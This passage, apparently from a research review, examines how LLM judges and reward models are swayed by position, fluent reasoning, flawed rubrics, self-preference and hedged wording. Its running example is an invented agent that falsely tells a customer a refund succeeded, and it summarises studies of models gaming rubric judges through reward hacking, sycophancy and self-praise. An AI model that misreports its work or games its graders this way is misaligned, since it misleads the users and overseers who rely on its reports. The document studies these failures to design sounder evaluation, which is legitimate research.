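Wang and colleagues also gave the judges multiple-choice questions with false expert endorsements attached to wrong options. R1 had a large advantage over V3 on subjects where it could often calculate the answer, but almost none where it had to rely on memory. The endorsements lowered R1's score by 3 points on math and 13 on chemistry, while V3's fell by 27 and 31. On history, R1 lost 17 points and V3 lost 18, and on psychology both lost 12. The distilled Llama did worse than the original on three of the four subjects, losing 32 points on history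 where the original lost 17.

Small differences in this study deserve little weight. The distilled Llama's accuracy on unaltered math questions ranges from 37% to 57% across the bias tests, even though each figure averages three runs. The difference between R1 and V3 on math is too large for this variation to explain easily.

Telling the judges which cues to ignore worked better than reasoning alone on one of the preference sets. With false majority claims present, V3, the judge without reasoning, scored 43%, and R1, the reasoning judge, scored 50%. After Wang and colleagues added a prompt warning against popular opinion, unverified authority, position and distractions, V3 reached 72% and R1 reached 68%. The benefit didn't extend to chemistry questions with majority claims, where the same prompt slightly lowered average accuracy.

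### Text that looks like reasoning

R1 tended to prefer whichever answer came second. On the Emerton pairs it was 60% accurate when the better answer came first and 85% accurate when it came second. Wang and colleagues suspected the model treated the earlier text as preliminary thinking and the later text as a conclusion. They tested this by inserting "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, and the preference for the second answer grew. They call this superficial reflection bias.

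Reasoning before the verdict isn't necessary for this bias, since V3 also showed it. V3 was more sensitive to position than R1 from the start. Its accuracy was 39% when the better Emerton answer came first and 93% when it came second. Wang and colleagues think the two models may share training data in which long deliberation leads up to a final answer. If so, training on reasoning can teach a model to favor text that looks like reasoning, whether or not the model reasons when it judges.

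The same problem arises when an answer comes with an argument for it. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers to factual and mathematical questions, either alone or with the answering model's reasoning. On one set of factual questions, Qwen3-8B answered only 23% correctly. When it judged its own answers, it accepted about half of the wrong ones when shown the answers alone, and 86% when also shown the reasoning. In one case, the reasoning about a Green Day music video first placed the song on the wrong album, then continued fluently to the wrong name.

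Stronger judges read the reasoning more skeptically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 29% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 8% with it, but it also rejected 44% of the correct answers instead of 9%. Its overall accuracy rose from 76% to 84%, mainly because wrong answers were common in this set. When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, every judge accepted more answers.

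Tu and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and inserted four true but irrelevant facts, such as the length of the Earth's orbit, at the start of the reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate dropped from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. The judges were treating the quality of the reasoning as evidence about the answer. This is sensible up to a point, since sound reasoning usually leads to a correct answer. But flawed reasoning is weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, because a model can reason badly and still answer correctly.

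Tu and colleagues did not let these judges reason before giving their verdicts, so the experiment doesn't establish whether a reasoning judge would notice more of the errors. It does show that fluent reasoning in a judge's context can strongly affect its verdict. A judge that reasons first also has its own rationale in context, so a fluent rationale with an early mistake could mislead it. Tu and colleagues found something close to this when models assessed answers they had just produced. Qwen3-8B approved 61% of its own answers, though only 37% were correct. Its approval rate was almost the same when it saw the answers and reasoning as an outside judge.

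### How reasoning changes the spread of scores

Reasoning also affects how a judge expresses uncertainty. When a direct-scoring judge is uncertain between two verdicts, it can give each a substantial probability. A judge that reasons first usually reaches a verdict in its rationale, and once it has written "so the first answer is better", it is nearly certain to choose the first answer. The uncertainty remains, but it is now in which rationale the judge happens to write.

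The judge in the earlier refund calculation chose the candid message 72.5% of the time overall, but after any single rationale its probability of choosing that message was either 95% or 20%. A developer has to sample many rationales to find out how much the judge's choice depends on the rationale.

When scores are used in training, this can change how strongly a small bias affects the model. Suppose a direct-scoring judge gives a confident answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives the same answer with a weakener a 90% chance of a 7 and a 10% chance of an 8. Averaging the possible scores gives rewards of 7.4 and 7.1. The gap is 0.3, but if these two answers are the whole group, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1 and −1 every time.

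Suppose a reasoning judge has the same overall probabilities but commits to a whole-number score in each rationale. The two answers tie 58% of the time, and both get an advantage of zero. The confident answer wins 36% of the time and the hedged one 6%, so the confident answer's average advantage is 0.36 − 0.06 = +0.30 instead of +1. The judge is just as biased as before, but its coarser scores pass less of the bias on to the model. They would also pass on less of a small preference for candor.

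Some experiments offer indirect evidence of this decisiveness. Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge each pair of answers in both orders, and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed or the judge called a tie. Ties made up 33% of comparisons with the basic prompt and 13% with a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning and a rubric, though the rubric may account for part of that difference. Feng and colleagues compared each judge's scores for single answers with its choices between pairs. Removing the explanation reduced agreement between the two for nine of 13 judges on the easy set but increased it for nine on the hard set, possibly because when two answers are nearly equal, each explanation pushes the judge toward a firm position that may change with the next explanation.

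### Whether the gains should extend to confidence

These results may not extend to a preference for confident answers. If a researcher randomizes the order of two answers, the first is exactly as likely to be right as the second, so a judge loses no accuracy by always ignoring position. But a model that sounds certain may be more likely to be right, so ignoring confidence could make a judge less accurate.

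For example, suppose a model writes "I am certain" in 60% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. If a judge can't check an answer and gives it a 50% chance of being right, reading the phrase should raise that estimate to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%. If the judge has checked and is 99% sure the answer is wrong, the phrase should raise its estimate only from 1% to about 3%. Reasoning can therefore reduce the influence of confidence by giving the judge better evidence, even without a rule to ignore confidence. Without better evidence, reasoning may give the judge a good argument for crediting the confident answer. That argument gets weaker as a model learns to write "I am certain" regardless of what it knows, but the judge might still accept it.

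The experiments support part of this distinction. Expert endorsements are often real evidence, and R1 resisted false endorsements no better than V3 on the subjects where answers were hardest to check. Unlike position, length is sometimes relevant. When Soumik cut comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, the judges rightly preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that ignored length as a rule might do worse on such pairs.

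But the distinction doesn't predict everything. Markdown is as irrelevant as position when the content is identical, yet chain of thought removed less than a third of the bias toward it. A majority opinion can be real evidence, yet false majority claims swayed R1 less than V3. Whether the judge can check the answer itself explains more of the pattern. The largest gains came on math, code and similar problems, and on padded answers to questions with a known solution.

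On that basis, reasoning should help most with candor about work, provided the judge has the log. Its effect on a correct but hedged answer, like the one about the Tay Bridge, is harder to predict. Once the judge has confirmed the date, it may conclude that the doubt was harmless, or that a correct answer didn't need it. If the judge always treats such doubt as unnecessary, tests that vary only order, padding or formatting won't detect the pattern.

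## Does reasoning first help a judge follow an honesty rubric?

Reasoning probably helps a judge follow an honesty rubric if the criteria are specific and the judge has the log. But there seems to be no published experiment that gives a judge an honesty rubric and varies only whether it reasons. Evidence from rubrics for medical advice, code, essays and general instructions suggests that reasoning can make a judge better at checking well-written criteria, but does much less to make up for missing or misleading ones.

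### How a rubric becomes a score

A rubric judge usually gives a verdict on each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts into a score. The developer can put all the criteria in one prompt or use a separate prompt for each, which requires more calls to the judge. HealthBench, a test built from medical conversations, has about 11 criteria per conversation, so scoring eight answers to one conversation would take about 90 calls with separate prompts instead of eight.

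Each verdict can be a yes or no, or a rating on a scale. A scale lets the judge give partial credit, for example to a message that hints at a problem without saying that the refund failed. With a yes-or-no criterion, the judge has to decide whether the hint is enough.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for yes-or-no criteria:

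score = [Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w| over all criteria

Here w is a criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something undesirable, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. An answer earns |w| points by meeting a criterion with a positive weight or avoiding one with a negative weight. A false claim therefore loses an answer 2 points whether the criterion is "makes a false claim" with a weight of −2 or "makes no false claim" with a weight of +2.

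### Scoring the two refund messages

Here is an invented rubric for the kettle refund, with verdicts from a judge that has the log and makes no mistakes.

| Criterion | Weight | False message | Candid message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer that the refund is on its way, with the amount and arrival date | 5 | Yes | No |
| Addresses the customer's request directly | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Is polite and easy to understand | 1 | Yes | Yes |
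| Makes no claim about the agent's work that the log contradicts | 2 | No | Yes |
| Discloses every part of the task that the agent didn't finish | 1 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **0.7** | **0.5** |

The false message wins because the 5-point criterion rewards any claim of completion, true or false. A developer who tested this rubric only on successful refunds wouldn't notice the problem, since an accurate report of a successful refund gets full marks.

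Changing that criterion to "The log shows that the customer got the refund" would lower the false message's score to 0.2 and leave the candid one's at 0.5, provided the judge checks the log instead of believing the message. The developer could also raise the combined weight of the two honesty criteria from 3 to more than 5. But the false message could outscore the candid one again if someone added another criterion that a false report can meet, such as giving a reference number.

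A gate removes the need for this balancing:

score = G × weighted score, where G = 0 if the report makes any false claim about the work, and 1 otherwise

The false message now gets 0, however polite or detailed it is, and the candid one keeps its 0.5. In a GRPO group split evenly between the two messages, the gate gives the candid message the +1 advantage that the false one had before.

A gate that covers only false claims would pass the Spotify report that left out the unfinished removals, so it should cover important omissions too. A gate also lets a single mistaken verdict decide the score. If the judge wrongly finds a false claim in the candid message, that message drops to 0 as well. And if every report in a training group fails the gate, the model learns nothing from that group. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a related approach that combines criteria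 in a hierarchy and has special rules for critical violations, though its examples are repetitive text and inconsistent language, not dishonesty.

### When the rubric is the problem

Models that write their own rubrics often leave honesty out. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers, and in many pairs the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Experts wrote a yes-or-no rubric for each request without seeing the answers. Seven judges compared the answers using no rubric, a model-generated rubric and the experts' rubric. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the better answer 39% of the time with no rubric, 58% with the generated rubric and 85% with the experts' rubric. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 57%, 60% and 83%. Each judge chose the better answer 22 to 28 percentage points more often with the experts' rubrics than with the generated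 ones.

Some of the failures directly concern candor. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL database queries into MongoDB queries in all cases, which isn't feasible. The experts' rubric requires the answer to admit this and define which cases it covers. The generated rubric requires particular software libraries and treats "all cases" as mandatory, so the judge using it rejects an answer that admits the limit and accepts one that claims to handle everything. Another user asks how much savings 120,000 will produce over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The generated rubric favors an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate.

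Better reasoning by the evaluator is unlikely to fix this, because people also did badly with generated rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators were 92% accurate with the experts' rubrics and 61% accurate with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini scored 83% and 54%. Extra computation didn't help either. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of generated rubrics from four to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. Jayarao and colleagues' safety results fit this pattern, since a written rubric helped their larger judges more than thinking did.

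RubricBench does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Judges without a rubric gave a verdict immediately, while judges with one worked through its criteria, so the rubric and the amount of analysis changed together. RM-R1, which reasons at length and can write its own criteria, was right only 44.6% of the time, worse than guessing. But Zhang and colleagues chose some pairs because judge models repeatedly made errors when reasoning about them, which makes the test unusually hard for judges like RM-R1.

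A poor rubric can also make a reasoning judge worse than it would be with no rubric. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to reason before giving a verdict, then tested them on 300 pairs of answers with rubrics of different quality. The judge based on Qwen3 was 61.0% accurate without a rubric, 74.7% with a good one and 49.3% with a poor one. For the judge based on Tulu 3, the figures were 50.3%, 58.5% and 39.6%. GPT-5 had rated the rubrics partly on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the other, so some of this difference comes from how it sorted them. Both judges always reasoned first, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning made them more or less likely to follow a poor rubric.

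As a remedy, Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to decide whether a rubric is helpful or misleading, and to ignore it if misleading. The Qwen3 judge trained this way reached 87.8% accuracy on RM-Bench, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary reasoning-trained judge. But if the labels are biased, the same training could teach a judge to ignore an honesty rubric. The method measures a rubric's effect using the score gap log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the judge gives the answer the label favors. A rubric counts as misleading if it makes this gap negative and lower than it was without the rubric. Suppose the label favors the false refund message, and the judge gives that message a 60% probability without a rubric, for a gap of 0.41. If an honesty rubric lowers the probability to 10%, the gap becomes −2.20 and the rubric counts as misleading.

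### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Even with the experts' rubrics, the best judges in RubricBench were wrong about 15% of the time. Sometimes a judge identified a failed requirement in its reasoning and then disregarded it. For example, one rubric required complete replacement code. The judge wrote that answer B didn't provide this, but chose B anyway for its better explanation. Under an honesty rubric, the same mistake would be noticing that the refund message is false and still preferring it for its clarity. A developer can prevent this by asking the judge only for a verdict on each criterion and having a program apply the gate.

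That won't help if the judge gets the honesty criterion itself wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues trained models on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or gpt-oss-120b to check the rubrics. They then looked for criteria that the training judge had newly credited but that three stronger judges all rejected. They sorted the 53,447 cases into three groups:

- In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements.
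- In 34.6%, the judge treated something implicit or missing as if the answer had stated it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a loose match, such as an answer on the right topic that didn't make the required point.

Any of these mistakes could let a vague message pass as an honest disclosure. Suppose a criterion requires the agent to say that the refund failed and that no money is on its way. The agent writes, "Your request is in our system. Some refunds need a manager's approval." A judge given the log can link the second sentence to the error there and might count it as a disclosure, but the customer would probably expect the money. Reasoning could make this mistake more likely by helping the judge make that link. A safer criterion would be whether a customer who hasn't seen the log would learn from the message that the refund failed.

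Training can make such mistakes more common. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even so, when Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model trained with a stronger judge to the original, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that reward including something, but its factual correctness had declined. The 5-point criterion in the refund rubric creates a similar incentive to include a confirmation whether or not it is true. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, self-praise and verbosity among the ways models exploit rubric judges.

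Requiring evidence for each verdict may help. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a fixed checklist, had it cite passages to support its decisions, and used 200 graded examples to adjust the results to match human grading. When GPT-4o graded student essays this way, its agreement with human graders was 0.71, compared with 0.44 when it gave only an overall score (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The checklist, citations and adjustment were all introduced together, so this gain can't be credited to reasoning. An honesty rubric also has to require evidence from the log, because a judge could accurately quote "on its way to your card" from a false refund message.

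### What happens when rubric judges reason more

Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison of judges before training is mildly encouraging. On scientific questions, OpenAI's small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the stronger judges on 90.8% of criteria, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first. gpt-oss-20b wrongly credited 5.7% of the criteria, and GPT-4o-mini 19.8%. But these are different models, so reasoning is only one possible explanation for the gap.

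Two studies varied the amount of reasoning within the same model. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) examines interference, which occurs when a judge changes its verdict on one criterion because other criteria are in the prompt. For only 36% of HealthBench conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on every criterion when it judged them together as when it judged them separately. Random variation explains little of this, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. In one example, a smaller judge gave an unsourced answer 3 out of 5 for factuality when it rated only that criterion, and 2 when it also rated comprehension and readability. A verdict on honesty could similarly depend on whether the rubric also covers warmth or completeness.

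More reasoning did not make the judge noticeably more consistent. With its thinking mode on, Qwen3-14B gave 76.5% of criteria on a set of scientific questions the same rating whether it judged them separately or together. With thinking off, the figure was 76.8%. The judge wrote a short analysis even with thinking off, so this compares more reasoning with less. Training the judge to match its own separate verdicts worked better, raising consistency to 90.0% with thinking off and 81.7% with it on.

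Judging each criterion in a separate prompt keeps the criteria from interfering with each other, but it isn't clearly more accurate. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 73% of verdicts when it judged criteria separately and 77% when it judged them together. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 83% and 82%.

In the other study, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) measured how much judges favor their own outputs. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an output failed a criterion, they recorded whether the judge wrongly marked it as met. They then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On a set of coding problems, GPT-5's ratio was 20.

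They then varied reasoning effort on simple instruction-following criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low, medium and high effort. By default, the model normally answers without extended thinking, so this is probably the closest of these studies to a test of judging with and without reasoning. Its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. GPT-5 showed no clear trend.

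The ratio can rise even when the judge passes fewer of its own failures. Suppose a judge without reasoning wrongly passes 20% of failed criteria both in its own outputs and in other models' outputs, for a ratio of 1. If reasoning reduces those rates to 8% and 5%, the ratio rises to 1.6. For honesty, the error rate on the reports being judged matters more than the ratio.

Self-preference could still affect training when the judge and the model it scores are the same or closely related. Adding the same bonus to every answer in a GRPO group would cancel out, but a judge that wrongly passes answers on honesty criteria they fail would raise only the scores of false reports, because candid reports already meet those criteria.

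Using several judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If five judges each wrongly passed a false report 30% of the time, independently of one another, a majority would pass it only 16% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the figure would stay at 30%. Pombal and colleagues found that judges from five model families tend to pass the same failed criteria. A majority vote of those judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4 but did not eliminate the bias. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as gpt-oss-120b, but the three groups of errors made up nearly the same shares of each model's total.

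Pombal and colleagues' method could provide the missing test of honesty rubrics. Researchers could replace the code with reports on tasks whose outcomes are known, vary the judge's reasoning, and count the dishonest reports it passes and the honest ones it fails.

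## Does reasoning first lessen the penalty on admitted uncertainty?

Reasoning first can reduce or increase the penalty judges give an answer for admitting uncertainty. In the most direct test, which used a single model from 2024, chain of thought halved the penalty when the judge compared two answers, but more than quadrupled it when the judge checked a correct answer against an answer key. Newer reward models that don't reason still penalize admitted uncertainty, but no one seems to have published a replication of the test with judges trained to reason.

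### How large the penalty was

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* measured the penalty with a test set, EMBER (Epistemic Marker Benchmark for Evaluator Robustness). The larger part has 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. GPT-4o rewrote each answer twice, once with a phrase expressing certainty (a strengthener) and once with a phrase expressing uncertainty (a weakener), and people checked the rewrites. The phrases were the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners most common in recent models' output. A judge saw the question, an answer key and one answer, and had to reply with only "Yes" or "No".

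The smaller part has 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect output. Here the judge had to pick the correct output without an answer key, and it judged each pair in both orders. Either output could be plain or include a strengthener or a weakener.

The table shows the accuracy of five judges, all 2024 models that gave their verdicts without reasoning. Each arrow goes from accuracy on plain answers to accuracy on answers with a weakener. GPT-4 wrote the single answers. In the pairs, only the correct output has the weakener.

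| Judge | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 → 47.8% | 46.8 → 87.2% | 77.0 → 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 → 91.8% | 67.9 → 76.2% | 88.5 → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 → 77.4% | 85.3 → 89.8% | 77.3 → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 → 88.5% | 86.5 → 88.5% | 92.9 → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 → 73.7% | 82.1 → 88.6% | 93.3 → 88.3% |

The judges said "No" more often when an answer contained weakeners, so their higher accuracy on wrong answers doesn't mean that weakeners helped them find errors. GPT-4o accepted 17.9% of the plain wrong answers and 11.4% of the hedged ones. A model trained on these verdicts would lose reward by hedging whether its answer was right or wrong, so the reward would never favor hedging.

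Hedging lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers even though the prompt included the answer key. On questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-4o accepted 98.4% of GPT-4's plain correct answers but only 76.7% of the hedged ones, and every verdict that changed went from right to wrong. Strengtheners lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct answers much less, from 92.7% to 91.2%, so the judge accepted plain correct answers more often than those with either kind of marker.

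*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that tended to favor answers with markers. This looks like an error in the main results, where the model's columns for correct and wrong answers appear to be swapped. The figures in the table above combine the paper's separate results for each question set, and they fit the general pattern.

The penalty was large enough to reverse Llama 3 70B's ranking of two models. It preferred GPT-4o's outputs to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time when neither had markers, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's. Both outputs in a comparison could be correct, or both could be wrong.

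The same judge lost 3 points when it had an answer key and 16.5 points when it had to find the correct output in a pair. The hedged side lost 36 points when the outputs might not have differed in correctness. These tasks differ in other ways, but the results suggest that wording matters more when the judge has less other evidence to use.

### What chain of thought changed

An appendix to the paper tests two remedies on Llama 3 70B: chain of thought, and a warning in the prompt that "the epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving." The table again shows accuracy without a weakener, accuracy with one, and the change in points.

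| Prompt | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 94.8 → 91.8% (−3.0) | 67.9 → 76.2% (+8.3) | 88.5 → 72.0% (−16.5) |
| Chain of thought | 93.6 → 80.0% (−13.6) | 78.2 → 82.7% (+4.5) | 94.8 → 87.1% (−7.7) |
| Warning | 93.6 → 89.3% (−4.3) | 75.6 → 84.0% (+8.4) | 88.3 → 74.1% (−14.2) |

The paper concludes that both remedies, chain of thought and a warning, make the judge more robust but don't remove the bias. This holds for the pairs, where chain of thought helped a good deal and the warning helped slightly. In the pairs that matter most for candor, the correct output had a weakener and the wrong one had a strengthener. The judge chose correctly in 75.8% of these without reasoning and 90.5% with it.

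The conclusion doesn't hold for correct answers that the judge checked against a key. On these 844 answers, weakeners reduced the number of correct verdicts by a net 25 without reasoning and by about 115 with it. On the 156 wrong answers, the shift did get smaller with reasoning, but only by about six answers.

Even in the pairs, much of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from the judge's greater overall accuracy. Hedging the correct output raised the judge's error rate from 11.5% to 28.0% without reasoning and from 5.2% to 12.9% with it, increases by factors of about 2.4 and 2.5. Reasoning left fewer pairs in which the judge was unsure, but there is little sign that it reduced the judge's bias against hedging, which matches the pattern for other biases.

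For a model in training, the average penalty for a weakener is what matters. Suppose "Yes" earns 1 point and "No" earns nothing, and the model is right half the time. Adding a weakener to 100 answers lowers the total score by about 0.5 × 3.0 + 0.5 × 8.3 = 5.7 points if the judge doesn't reason, and 0.5 × 13.6 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 9.1 points if it does. On these figures, reasoning reduces the penalty for hedging only for answers with less than about a 26% chance of being right. That threshold is rough because there were few wrong answers.

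Reasoning may have helped with the pairs because it gave the judge a chance to check facts, such as whether 51 is really prime. With an answer key, the judge only has to match the answer to the key, which Llama 3 70B already did well without reasoning. Reasoning may have hurt there because writing a rationale gave the judge room to interpret the weakener. It might write, for instance, that the output "does not commit to an answer", and then count that against the answer. This explanation is a guess, and the two tasks also differ in format, so the answer key may not be what made the difference.

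### Is "I cannot provide a definitive answer" an answer?

Some of EMBER's weakeners can be read as refusals to answer. If a model writes, "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but the Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879," a strict grader could reasonably say that the model declined to answer and then mentioned a date. In that case, the lower score would reflect a defensible reading of the sentence rather than a bias against candor.

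This objection applies to about a quarter of the weakeners. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" accounts for 10.3% of them and "I don't know" for 4.4%. "Seems unlikely" (6.7%) and "not be entirely accurate" (3.4%) can suggest that the answer is false. If GPT-4o had rejected every answer with one of these four phrases and ignored all the other weakeners, its accuracy on correct answers would have fallen by about 23 points. It actually fell by 19, so the objection could in principle account for the whole drop. It could also account for the 13.6 points that Llama 3 70B lost with chain of thought, but for at most half of the 47 points that Llama 3 8B lost.

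People had little trouble with the same phrases. Nine annotators, in three groups of three, graded 100 of the answers, and each group saw only one version. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain answers and on those with strengtheners, and 87.0% accurate on those with weakeners, a difference of one verdict in 300. Annotators agreed somewhat less on answers with weakeners (0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain answers), so the phrases may have caused a little confusion.

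This result is weaker evidence of human fairness than it looks, because it combines correct and wrong answers. A grader who rejects more of both loses accuracy on the correct ones but gains some back on the wrong ones. By the same combined measure, Llama 3 70B without reasoning lost only 1.2 points on GPT-4's answers, while GPT-4o lost 15. The human result makes a bias as large as GPT-4o's unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one as small as Llama 3 70B's.

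The objection is weaker for the pairs, because a correct output with an awkward disclaimer still gives the user the right information, while the alternative is false. The best reply to the objection is that reward models also penalize much milder phrases.

### Reward models that can't reason

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five scalar reward models, including some of the highest-ranked. The only hedge they used was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is", which clearly commits to an answer. When they added it to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer with the hedge.

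Fein and colleagues say that a reward model able to do the task should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. This ranking allows a small penalty for needless doubt but requires some credit for doubting a wrong answer. It comes closer to rewarding candor than EMBER's standard, under which a judge should ignore doubt. The reward models failed the ranking on the wrong answers, just as they failed EMBER's standard on the correct ones.

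They also found a remedy that involves no reasoning. They recorded each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, for hedged and plain versions of the same answers. They averaged the difference between the two to get a direction associated with hedging, then subtracted the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. Afterwards, the models scored plain wording higher on questions where they ranked the answers correctly and hedged wording higher where they didn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. Scalar models evidently had some information about when doubt was appropriate, but the general penalty on hedging had obscured it.

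One of the five models, an older one from the open-source project OpenAssistant, had shown the penalty two years earlier. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave it questions about capital cities followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", with no answer after it. The average score was 4.03 for plain openings, 0.82 for strengtheners and −1.86 for weakeners. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners corresponds to a 99.7% chance that the plain one is preferred. Because the replies contained no answers, the scores reflect how the model rates the phrases themselves and can't show how a phrase would weigh against a factual error.

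Confidence stated as a number has a similar effect. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took answers from RewardBench and added a line giving a confidence from 0 to 10. They had reward models compare two copies of the same answer, one with a confidence of 7 or more and the other with 3 or less. The models consistently favored the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was originally preferred or rejected. When the better answer had low confidence and the worse answer had high confidence, the models chose the worse answer much more often than they did without the scores.

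Leng and colleagues propose two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on answers that people chose and low confidence on answers that they rejected. The other, called PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, gets a score r for the answer itself, and then calculates:

reward = r + 2 × (r − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

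Confidence runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the recent average score is 1. An answer with a score of 2 earns 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.4 if it stated 20%. An answer with a score of 0 earns −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.6 at 20%. The model therefore earns more by admitting doubt about a poor answer, which never earned it more under EMBER's judges. The formula would also work with a reasoning judge's scores, since the judge would never see the confidence statement.

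Both remedies improved calibration, but the models' stated confidence still didn't separate good answers from bad ones very well, which limits how much a reward for accurate doubt can help. On school math problems, the first remedy reduced the gap between an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's stated confidence and its accuracy by about 6 percentage points. The AUROC, which here is the probability that the model states more confidence in a random correct answer than in a random wrong one, rose only from 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

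### Why raters and graders treat doubt differently

Zhou and colleagues traced the reward model's penalty to the people who labeled its training data. In four preference datasets, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. They concluded that human raters are biased against uncertainty, which seems to contradict EMBER's finding that people are nearly neutral.

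The difference in task explains most of this. EMBER's annotators had an answer key and only had to decide whether an answer was correct, so expressed doubt was irrelevant. Preference raters usually have no key, so they can reasonably treat doubt as evidence that an answer is wrong, as can a judge that can't check the answer. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine language models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, 53% of the answers expressing certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those expressing doubt.

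EMBER holds the content fixed, but Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in existing texts, where the content varied. Hedged texts may have lost more often because their answers were worse, so we can't tell from the preference data whether raters disliked the doubt or the answers themselves.

The labels' bias against weakeners is also small. Assuming equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, those with weakeners lost about 53% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 0.12. The reward model's gap of 5.89 is nearly fifty times as large. The model may have amplified a slight preference, or it may have scored the bare openings strangely because they were unlike anything in its training data.

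*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Hosking and colleagues in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in more assertive text. Such raters would label confident answers too favorably when they contain errors, which is when confidence does the most harm.

Raters mark down expressions of doubt, but these help people who have to act on an answer. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game with an AI helper. Participants gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored nothing if they chose to look the answer up. Shown only the opening of each reply, they relied on about 90% of the confident replies and chose to look up the answer for about 90% of the hedged ones. They also relied on plain statements about 90% of the time, so wording that a judge treats as neutral sounds confident to users.

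When the helper expressed doubt only about its wrong answers, participants made the right choice 97% of the time. In another version, five of the helper's first 20 answers were wrong but confident, and participants made the right choice only 86% of the time even after the helper became reliable. Those who had started with an underconfident helper recovered to 98%. Early overconfidence therefore harmed participants' later choices more than early underconfidence did, and the judges in EMBER push models toward overconfidence.

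### Newer judges

Evidence about judges from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a study of bias in judges that can use tools, still cites EMBER as its evidence that judges penalize uncertainty. In the closest test of reasoning in newer judges, Jayarao and colleagues switched thinking on and off but did not test hedging.

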